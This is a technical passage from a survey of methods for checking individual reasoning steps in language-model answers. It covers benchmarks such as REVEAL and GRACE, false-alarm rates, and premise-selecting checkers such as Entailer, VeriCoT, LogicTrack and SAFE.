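The REVEAL results are good evidence for checking steps separately but weak evidence that the models could judge logic. About 77% of the answers contain a step that the retrieved paragraphs don't fully support, while only 18.5% contain an invalid inference. A system can therefore do well at judging whole answers by checking facts alone. GPT-3 scored 71.9% on whole answers even though it caught only about a quarter of the invalid logical steps.

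A working system would also have to classify each step as a fact or an inference, because this scheme checks facts against the paragraphs and inferences against the earlier steps. The best model at this classification, PaLM-2-L, had a macro-F1 of 64.1%.

### How reliable the labels are

The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the answers because at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on, which left the 1,002 answers. The checkers' scores therefore come from the clearer cases and would probably be lower on an unfiltered set.

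Among the disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify. A program could settle many of these. Unclear references appeared in 31% of the disputed steps, and 29% followed an invalid earlier step.

A step labeled "unsupported" can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In 13 of these, the paragraph was relevant, but a reader needed extra knowledge to connect it with the step, for example that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. In most of the others, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs.

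The results also rest on a small number of invalid steps, between about 160 and 250 depending on which of the paper's figures is right, and the F1 for this class is half of the macro-F1 score. A sample this size is enough to establish a 30-point gap between the NLI model and PaLM-2-L, but not a gap of two or three points.

Noisy labels do more damage when people use them to train step checkers. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested this by flipping some of the labels in a large collection of mathematical steps, and found that one common type of step-scoring model was highly sensitive to the errors.

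Finally, the answers are short and direct, with 3.4 steps on average. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that newer models hesitate, backtrack and correct themselves, and that existing measures don't allow for this. If a model makes a mistake, writes "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" and then fixes the error, a checker that fails a chain for any invalid step will still reject the whole chain.

### The part of REVEAL in LLM-AggreFact

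The REVEAL part of LLM-AggreFact covers only attribution. Its test set has 1,710 paragraph-claim pairs. The paragraphs average 103 words and the claims 11 words, and 77% of the claims are unsupported.

*MiniCheck* also reports results for the same 11-billion-parameter NLI model. Its balanced accuracy is 87.2% on REVEAL, almost the same as GPT-4's 87.8%, but averages only 61.0% over the benchmark's ten datasets. A high score on the REVEAL portion therefore shows that a checker can compare a short factual sentence with a short Wikipedia paragraph, but does not reliably predict performance on longer or more varied texts. A model can also score 87% on this portion and still reject more than half of the valid inferences in the same answers.

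The rest of LLM-AggreFact requires little step-by-step reasoning either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 of the benchmark's development examples. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the human label and sorted them by type. Most located a passage that states or contradicts the claim. In every dataset, at most about 0.9% of the explanations verified a sequence of steps. The true share may be somewhat higher, because they discarded the examples that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, which may have needed more reasoning.

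Rao and Callison-Burch also tested claims based on school arithmetic problems, on which a specialized checker with 7 billion parameters performed close to chance. In a separate example, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F. A much smaller checker that writes out its reasoning was right to accept the claim, but its reasoning falsely stated that 100C is equivalent to 100F.

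### Newer models on a similar test

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a more recent collection of labelled steps, with 2,044 steps from 437 answers written by ten models. The models received all the necessary documents in advance, so a failed search can't explain an unsupported step, as it often can in REVEAL. Agreement between the annotators was also much higher than in REVEAL, at 0.82, although the measure is slightly different. To keep the test hard, Pham, Le and Luu chose answers on which three language models had disagreed.

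The grounding half of the collection uses questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the inference half uses logic questions from law school, business school and civil service exams. The table shows average F1 scores for identifying faulty steps. Errors are more common in the grounding half, which affects F1, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Checker | Grounding | Inference |
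|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 77.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on GRACE | 77.4% | 55.2% |

The pattern resembles the one in REVEAL. After training, the two small checkers came within about four points of GPT-5.4 on grounding but were still 18 and 28 points behind Gemini-3.1-Pro on inference. Training on labelled inferences did raise their inference scores by about 25 and 18 points, which suggests that the NLI model in REVEAL did poorly on inferences partly because it had not been trained on such examples. The comparison is less controlled than in REVEAL, which separates facts from inferences within the same answer, because here the grounding and inference halves contain different questions.

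*GRACE* also complicates the case for checking steps one at a time. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5% overall when it labelled all the steps in one pass, and 67.3% when it labelled each step separately, seeing only the steps up to that one. Qwen3.5-27B scored 74.6% in one pass and 75.6% step by step. These scores are consistent with the earlier result, because the single pass still gives a verdict on each step, whereas the weak method in REVEAL gave one verdict on the whole answer. A newer model may therefore need to judge every step, but may not need a separate query for each.

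Adding a list of common errors to the prompt helped both models. Without it, Gemma-4-31B's single-pass score fell from 77.5% to 68.8%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6% to 68.7%. The list includes errors such as treating a sufficient condition as necessary, or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow.

Checking only the final answer would miss many of these errors. In *GRACE*, 49.5% of answers with at least one faulty step still reached the right conclusion.

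### How many flags are correct

Even a fairly accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms when invalid steps are rare. Take 1,000 steps of which 87.5% are valid, the figure in the text of the REVEAL paper, and a checker that is right 75% of the time on valid and invalid steps alike:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 875 valid steps | 656 | 219 |
| 125 invalid steps | 31 | 94 |

Only 94 (30%) of the 313 steps the checker flags are invalid. It is much more reliable when it accepts a step, since 656 of the 687 accepted steps (95%) are valid. If 80% of the steps were valid, 43% of its flags would be correct.

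If a checker is equally accurate on valid and invalid steps, its accuracy must match the share of steps that are valid, here 87.5%, for half of its flags to be correct. The required accuracy rises as reasoning improves. If 98% of steps are valid, the checker with 75% accuracy is correct in only about 6% of its flags.

The estimated rates for REVEAL show a similar pattern. About 25% of the NLI model's flags on logical steps were correct, compared with about 60% of PaLM-2-L's. Someone who reviewed every flag from the NLI model by hand would have spent three quarters of the time on valid steps. That may be acceptable when an undetected error would do serious harm, but an automatic system that discarded every flagged step would lose most of the sound reasoning.

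### How many chains pass

False alarms add up over a chain. If the checker accepts 75% of valid steps and its errors are independent, it accepts every step of a valid ten-step chain only 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). At PaLM-2-L's estimated rate of 88%, it would do so about 29% of the time.

If one of the ten steps is invalid, the same checker flags at least one step 98% of the time (1 − 0.25 × 0.75⁹), but it flags the invalid step itself only 75% of the time. The remaining detections are false alarms on valid steps, and a test that scores only the verdict on the whole chain counts them as correct. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of human-labelled solutions to difficult mathematical problems, therefore also scores checkers on each step and on whether they find the first error.

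A checker that misjudges one step in a chain will probably misjudge others, because the steps share a subject, a vocabulary and a style. Its errors are therefore unlikely to be independent. Suppose it accepts 95% of valid steps in half of the chains and 55% in the other half. Its average is still 75%, but about 30% of valid ten-step chains now pass, nearly all of them from the easier half. If it were always right or always wrong about an entire chain, 75% would pass, the highest figure possible with that average.

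Clustering concentrates the false alarms in fewer chains but doesn't change the share of flags that are correct, which remains 30% in the example above. It can also make the checker miss more bad chains. If a chain contains two invalid steps, a checker with independent errors misses both 6% of the time (0.25²), while one whose errors always occur together misses both 25% of the time.

REVEAL can't show how strongly such errors cluster in long chains, because its answers contain only about 1.2 logical steps each. To measure this, researchers would need to label every step in long chains and report both how often a checker accepts a whole valid chain and how often it accepts a single valid step.

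## Step checkers that select the premises of each step

The NLI model that did poorly on REVEAL's logical steps received all the earlier steps and had to identify the relevant ones. Several other systems first select the premises that a step needs. Their designers faced three problems already known from checking summaries: too much text at once, confusion between whether a claim is true and whether it is supported, and reliance on shared words. Each system addresses only some of these problems.

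### Entailer: separate scores for truth and support

*Entailer*, a question-answering system by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), works backwards from a possible answer to premises that would entail it. One language model with 11 billion parameters proposes the premises, estimates the probability that each is true, and estimates the probability that together they entail the answer. The score of a one-step argument is the product of these estimates:

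score = (truth scores of all premises, multiplied together) × entailment score

One example is the argument that penguins can fly because all birds can fly and penguins are birds. If the two premises have truth scores of 0.02 and 0.99 and the entailment score is 0.98, the product is about 0.02. The separate scores show that the inference is valid and that the low product comes from the false first premise.

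To train the model to make this distinction, Tafjord and colleagues used an early version of Entailer to generate arguments for wrong answers to science questions. One argument was that a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers judged 3,673 such arguments, deciding separately whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

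On two collections of multiple-choice questions, the answer with the best argument was right 75.2% and 75.4% of the time. Asking the same model directly whether each answer was true gave 75.2% and 74.1%, so choosing by argument did not lower accuracy or clearly raise it. Six annotators rated explanations for 100 correct answers and found that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's explanations, compared with 34% for an earlier system, Macaw. Neither test measures how accurate the entailment score is by itself.

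Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the model got right when asked directly but wrong when it relied on arguments. False premises caused 33% of these errors, faulty reasoning caused 47%, and problems with the questions accounted for the other 20%. The most common reasoning fault was a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion. Such a premise entails the conclusion, so a high entailment score is correct, but the argument gives no further reason to believe the conclusion.

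Entailer judges whether the premises are true separately from whether they support the conclusion, and it keeps the premises short. It doesn't discourage premises that copy the conclusion's words. Because the same model proposes the premises and judges whether they are true, Entailer can't catch the model's own factual errors.

### Natural Program: each step cites its premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first asked ChatGPT whether whole chains of reasoning were correct. It answered "Correct" almost every time, even though half of the chains contained mistakes. They suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the model, so they designed a format called Natural Program, in which the model lists and numbers the facts in the question, then writes numbered steps that each cite the facts and earlier steps they use. ChatGPT then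 checks each step in a separate query that contains only that step and its cited premises, and a chain passes if all its steps pass.

The test used 50 valid and 50 faulty chains from each of six collections of problems. Because the two groups are equal in size, the average in the last column is the balanced accuracy.

| What ChatGPT received | Valid chains accepted | Faulty chains rejected | Average |
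|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain, two worked examples | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it, one worked example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and its cited premises, no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| One step and its cited premises, one worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Leaving out the uncited text raised the average by 12 points, much as splitting articles had helped an NLI model trained on short premises. The worked example added 16 points.

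The benefit also varied greatly between tasks. The method caught 84% of faulty chains on one set of school arithmetic problems but only 40% on another. On the second set, taking a majority vote of ten answers for each step, instead of one answer, raised the share only from 38% to 40%. ChatGPT's mistakes on these steps were evidently not random, so asking again helped little. On a task where every step depends on all the previous ones, the method caught 6% of faulty chains, no better than checking the whole chain.

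When Ling and colleagues discarded chains that failed the check, final answers became slightly less accurate, partly because some of the discarded chains had correct answers but faulty steps. In one, ChatGPT correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches but cited only the premise that April had 0.35 inches less than March, which doesn't support the calculation without March's figure.

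Natural Program solves the problem of giving the checker too much text, provided that each step cites the right premises. It doesn't cleanly separate whether a step is true from whether its premises support it, because it lets the checker use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November. Ling and colleagues didn't test whether words shared by a step and its premises influence the verdicts.

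### ReCEval: premises taken from the step itself

ReCEval, described earlier, takes the premises from the step itself and uses an NLI model to test whether they entail the step's conclusion. It also uses the model to compare the conclusion with each sentence of the problem and each earlier conclusion, and lowers the step's score if any of them contradicts it. The chain gets the score of its worst step.

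Prasad and colleagues raised the correlation with inserted hallucinations in science arguments from 0.62, for the best *ROSCOE* score, to 0.89. The gains on real errors were much smaller. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for logical errors in model-written arithmetic solutions, and from 0.10 to 0.16 for answers to questions about a passage.

The choice of premises mattered a great deal. On development data, the entailment score's correlation with inserted hallucinations rose from 0.71 to 0.89 when the steps were divided into premises and conclusions using human annotations instead of a program. Some errors that appear to come from the NLI model therefore result from not giving it the right premises.

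Prasad and colleagues also used the scores to choose among 20 solutions to each arithmetic problem. Choosing by the correctness score raised the share of right answers from 17.3% to 19.6%, and adding the informativeness score raised it to 20.5%. Choosing by the best *ROSCOE* score gave 19.0%.

In a small comparison on 50 chains, a prompted GPT-3.5 did about as well as the NLI model. GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.86 for hallucinations and 0.91 for negated statements, while the NLI model's was 0.89 and 0.88. All of these errors were artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on a model's own mistakes.

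The entailment test needs steps that restate their premises, and "Anna has 36 eggs" doesn't. The contradiction test, like the one in *ROSCOE*, would let "Anna has 24 eggs" pass. ReCEval shortens the text and doesn't require the premises to be true, but it still uses an ordinary NLI model and so keeps any reliance that model has on shared words.

### VeriCoT: a logic solver tests the entailment

*VERICOT*, by Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), replaces the NLI model with a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A language model translates the premises and the step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. If the solver determines that the premises and the negation of the step can't all be true together, the premises entail the step.

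HANS pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". In logic, these become Paid(actor, doctor) and Paid(doctor, actor). The solver finds that the first can be true while the second is false, since the actor may have paid the doctor without being paid back. It therefore rejects the hypothesis, even though every word in it also appears in the premise.

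Shared words alone can't make the solver accept a step, because names such as "Paid" are only labels to it. Replacing "Paid" with "R7" everywhere wouldn't change the verdict. The solver would reject the invalid step about Dana in the nurse example, despite the repeated wording.

VeriCoT processes each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, reusing names from earlier formulas where it can.
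2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts what the chain has established so far, and whether it follows from it.
3. If neither is the case, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common knowledge, and the solver tests the step again.
4. Optionally, a language model judges whether the source supports the added premises, or whether they are acceptable as common knowledge.

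In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and a step states that he is at most 18 in 2023. The step follows only after the language model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Feng and colleagues write that the step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise. But a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so a solver should find the step neutral (unsupported), not contradictory. People also easily confuse neutral with contradiction.

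The next table shows results for chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is calculated from the other published figures.

| Questions | Chains that pass | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Passing the check strongly indicated a right answer on logic puzzles but only weakly in biomedicine, where the difference was about four points. Feng and colleagues call the third column "precision", but it counts right answers, not valid steps. Without human labels for the steps, nobody can tell how many of the failed chains were sound.

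When Feng and colleagues turned off the stage that adds premises, the share of chains that passed fell to between 0.6% and 3.3%. But a step passes the entailment check trivially if an added premise repeats it. In the Charlie example, the first added premise is identical to the first step. This is harmless there because the question states the same facts, but the solver has only confirmed that a statement entails itself. VeriCoT relies on a language model to judge attribution, which is whether the question supports the premise.

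That model accepted 87% to 96% of the premises taken from a source and 84% to 93% of those from common knowledge. These percentages are weak evidence of the premises' quality because they rest on a language model's judgments.

Feng and colleagues also let the model revise failed chains using the solver's reports. On logic puzzles, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. Some revisions may have fixed gaps in the reasoning, but others may only have made the steps easier to translate.

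Shared words and the truth of the premises don't affect how VeriCoT's solver tests entailment, but both can affect the stages that depend on a language model. For example, if the translator followed the word order and turned "The doctor was paid by the actor" into Paid(doctor, actor), the solver would accept the false hypothesis that the doctor paid the actor.

### How often translations and citations fail

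Ansari and Liza (2026) provide some evidence of how common such mistakes are in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*. They used P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with step-by-step solutions written by people, in which each step cites its premises. The problems were already translated into logic, so OpenAI's o3-mini had to translate only the steps. It produced a usable formula for 1,371 of the 1,514 steps, and the solver could check 1,305 of these.

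| Result | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Follows from all the premises of the problem, but not from the cited ones | 191 |
| Does not follow: human reasoning error | 21 |
| Does not follow: translation error | 11 |
| Does not follow: error in the collection's own formulas | 7 |

Of the 230 steps that failed the first check, only 21 (9%) were clear reasoning errors. Most failed because their citations were incomplete or mistaken. In one case, the first premise was that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second was that he belonged to two parliaments. The writer concluded that some German politician belonged to both, but cited only the second premise. If people often leave out a premise, language models probably do too, so a checker given only the cited premises will reject many conclusions that the full problem supports.

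Checking failed steps again with all the premises would solve much of this problem. A solver suits this second check because, in classical logic, a step that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. However, the premises must not contradict one another, because contradictory premises entail every statement. ChatGPT, by contrast, became less accurate when Ling and colleagues also gave it the uncited text.

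One of the 21 reasoning errors shows the value of a solver. According to one premise, a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it is neither, which doesn't follow because one of the two could still be true. The step reuses nearly all of the premise's words, so a checker that relied on word matching would probably accept it.

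For 50 of the steps that passed, Ansari and Liza also compared the translation with the original. They judged 46 translations faithful, three stronger than the original and one different in meaning. Because the sample is small, the true share of faithful translations could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

Ordinary prose would probably be harder to translate than these problems, which were written with logic in mind. Even so, Ansari and Liza had to exclude 354 of the 763 problems because the collection's own formulas did not support the answer marked as correct.

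### LogicTrack: a solver check before the next step

VeriCoT checks a chain after the model has finished it, when later steps may already rest on a mistake. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to list the premises of the step, any unstated assumptions (such as "a father is a parent") and the conclusion. The system then translates the step and calculates a score:

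score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the assumptions are acceptable, and none of them conflict. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion and 0 if it disproves it. A conclusion that the solver neither proves nor disproves gets partial credit, so a lenient cut-off could let neutral steps through. If the score is too low, the model receives an error report and rewrites the step.

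This raised GPT-4o-mini's answer accuracy across eight question sets from 70.7% to 78.5%. For Gemini 2.5 on logic problems, the share of steps that failed the solver check fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, but answer accuracy also fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.6%.

The large drop in failed steps is hard to interpret, because Hu and colleagues measured it with the same kind of solver check that had guided the rewriting. A model can reduce the number of failed steps by reasoning better or by choosing wording that is easier to translate.

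Another experiment suggests that a model can answer more questions correctly even when a smaller share of its steps passes the check. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of faulty steps followed by corrections, so that it could go back and correct itself without a solver. The trained model answered 68.1% of questions correctly, compared with 56.8% for the untrained model with the solver. But the share of verified steps in its correct answers was roughly 58%, compared with 83% for the untrained model with the solver.

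LogicTrack lists the assumptions and scores them separately from the inference, so it distinguishes truth from support more clearly than Natural Program does. Like VeriCoT, it still needs faithful translations and a language model to judge the assumptions.

### SAFE: checking evidence while the model reasons

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) also checks each step as the model writes it, but without a solver. It answers questions that require facts from several passages. Each step must express a single relation between two things, such as (Lake Eden, located in, Alberta). A separate checker with 8 billion parameters reads the question, ten passages and the steps so far, then returns a verdict, a diagnosis of any error and guidance on what to do next. The model can retry a rejected step up to three times.

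Kwon and colleagues trained the checker mainly on correct chains and on chains into which a larger model had inserted errors. They then studied the mistakes made in actual use, such as confusing similar names, and added 848 examples of them. This raised average accuracy from 82.7% to 85.6%. As with TrueTeacher's summaries, training data closer to the errors of real systems gave better results than artificial errors alone.

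The next table shows average accuracy on three question sets. In self-checking, the model that writes the steps also checks them.

| Model writing the steps | No checking | Self-checking | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% |

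SAFE improved all five models, while self-checking made four of them worse. SAFE also helped stronger models in a smaller test, raising GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. The test questions suited the method, because Kwon and colleagues had removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each collection for which their program could find no complete path through the evidence.

Detecting errors accounts for only part of the gain, since the checker also guides the model on what to look for next, even after a correct step. Gemma-3-12B gained 8.4 points with the full system, but only 4.1 when the checker gave a diagnosis without guidance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two gains were 18.8 and 11.3 points. Many of the rejected steps were not false, as about 64% of the errors that SAFE detected were procedural, such as repeating a known fact or pursuing something irrelevant.

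In one example, the question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. One passage describes Eden, a community in New York, and another places Lake Eden in Alberta. A model checking its own work accepted the step that Lake Eden is in New York, apparently because both names contain "Eden". SAFE's checker rejected the step and pointed to the Alberta passage.

A single case can't show that SAFE is free of this weakness. Its checker is still a language model that reads ordinary text, though it was trained on examples with confusingly similar names. SAFE also simplifies the claim without shortening the evidence, since the checker reads all ten passages each time. It does address the problem of treating a true claim as a supported one, because it accepts only facts that the passages contain. By contrast, when one self-checking model failed to find a city's population in the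 passages, it generated an instruction to use external sources.

### Summary-style checkers on reasoning steps in 2026

Some recent systems apply methods from summary checking to reasoning more directly. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) pairs each step with the most similar sentence in the evidence. If the two are similar enough, the step's evidence score is:

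evidence score = 0.5 + a × P(entailment) − b × P(contradiction)

Here a and b are fixed weights, and the score stays between 0 and 1. The method averages this score over all steps and combines the average with measures of coherence and quality.

This design repeats two weaknesses of SummaC, because it compares each step with only one sentence and averages the scores.

*FaithRL* (2026) instead prompts a language model to decide whether the evidence fully supports a piece of reasoning, and tells it to ignore world knowledge. This instruction may not be enough, because GPT-4o often relied on its own knowledge when Lee and colleagues told it to follow an altered reference answer.

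There seems to be no published comparison of AlignScore or MiniCheck with prompted models on logical steps. The closest evidence is the REVEAL comparison, but its NLI model did not receive a selected set of premises, so the result doesn't show how well a checker like MiniCheck would do with only the premises each step needs. Researchers could test this by running MiniCheck and a prompted model on the same human-labelled steps, once with only the necessary premises and once with all the earlier text.
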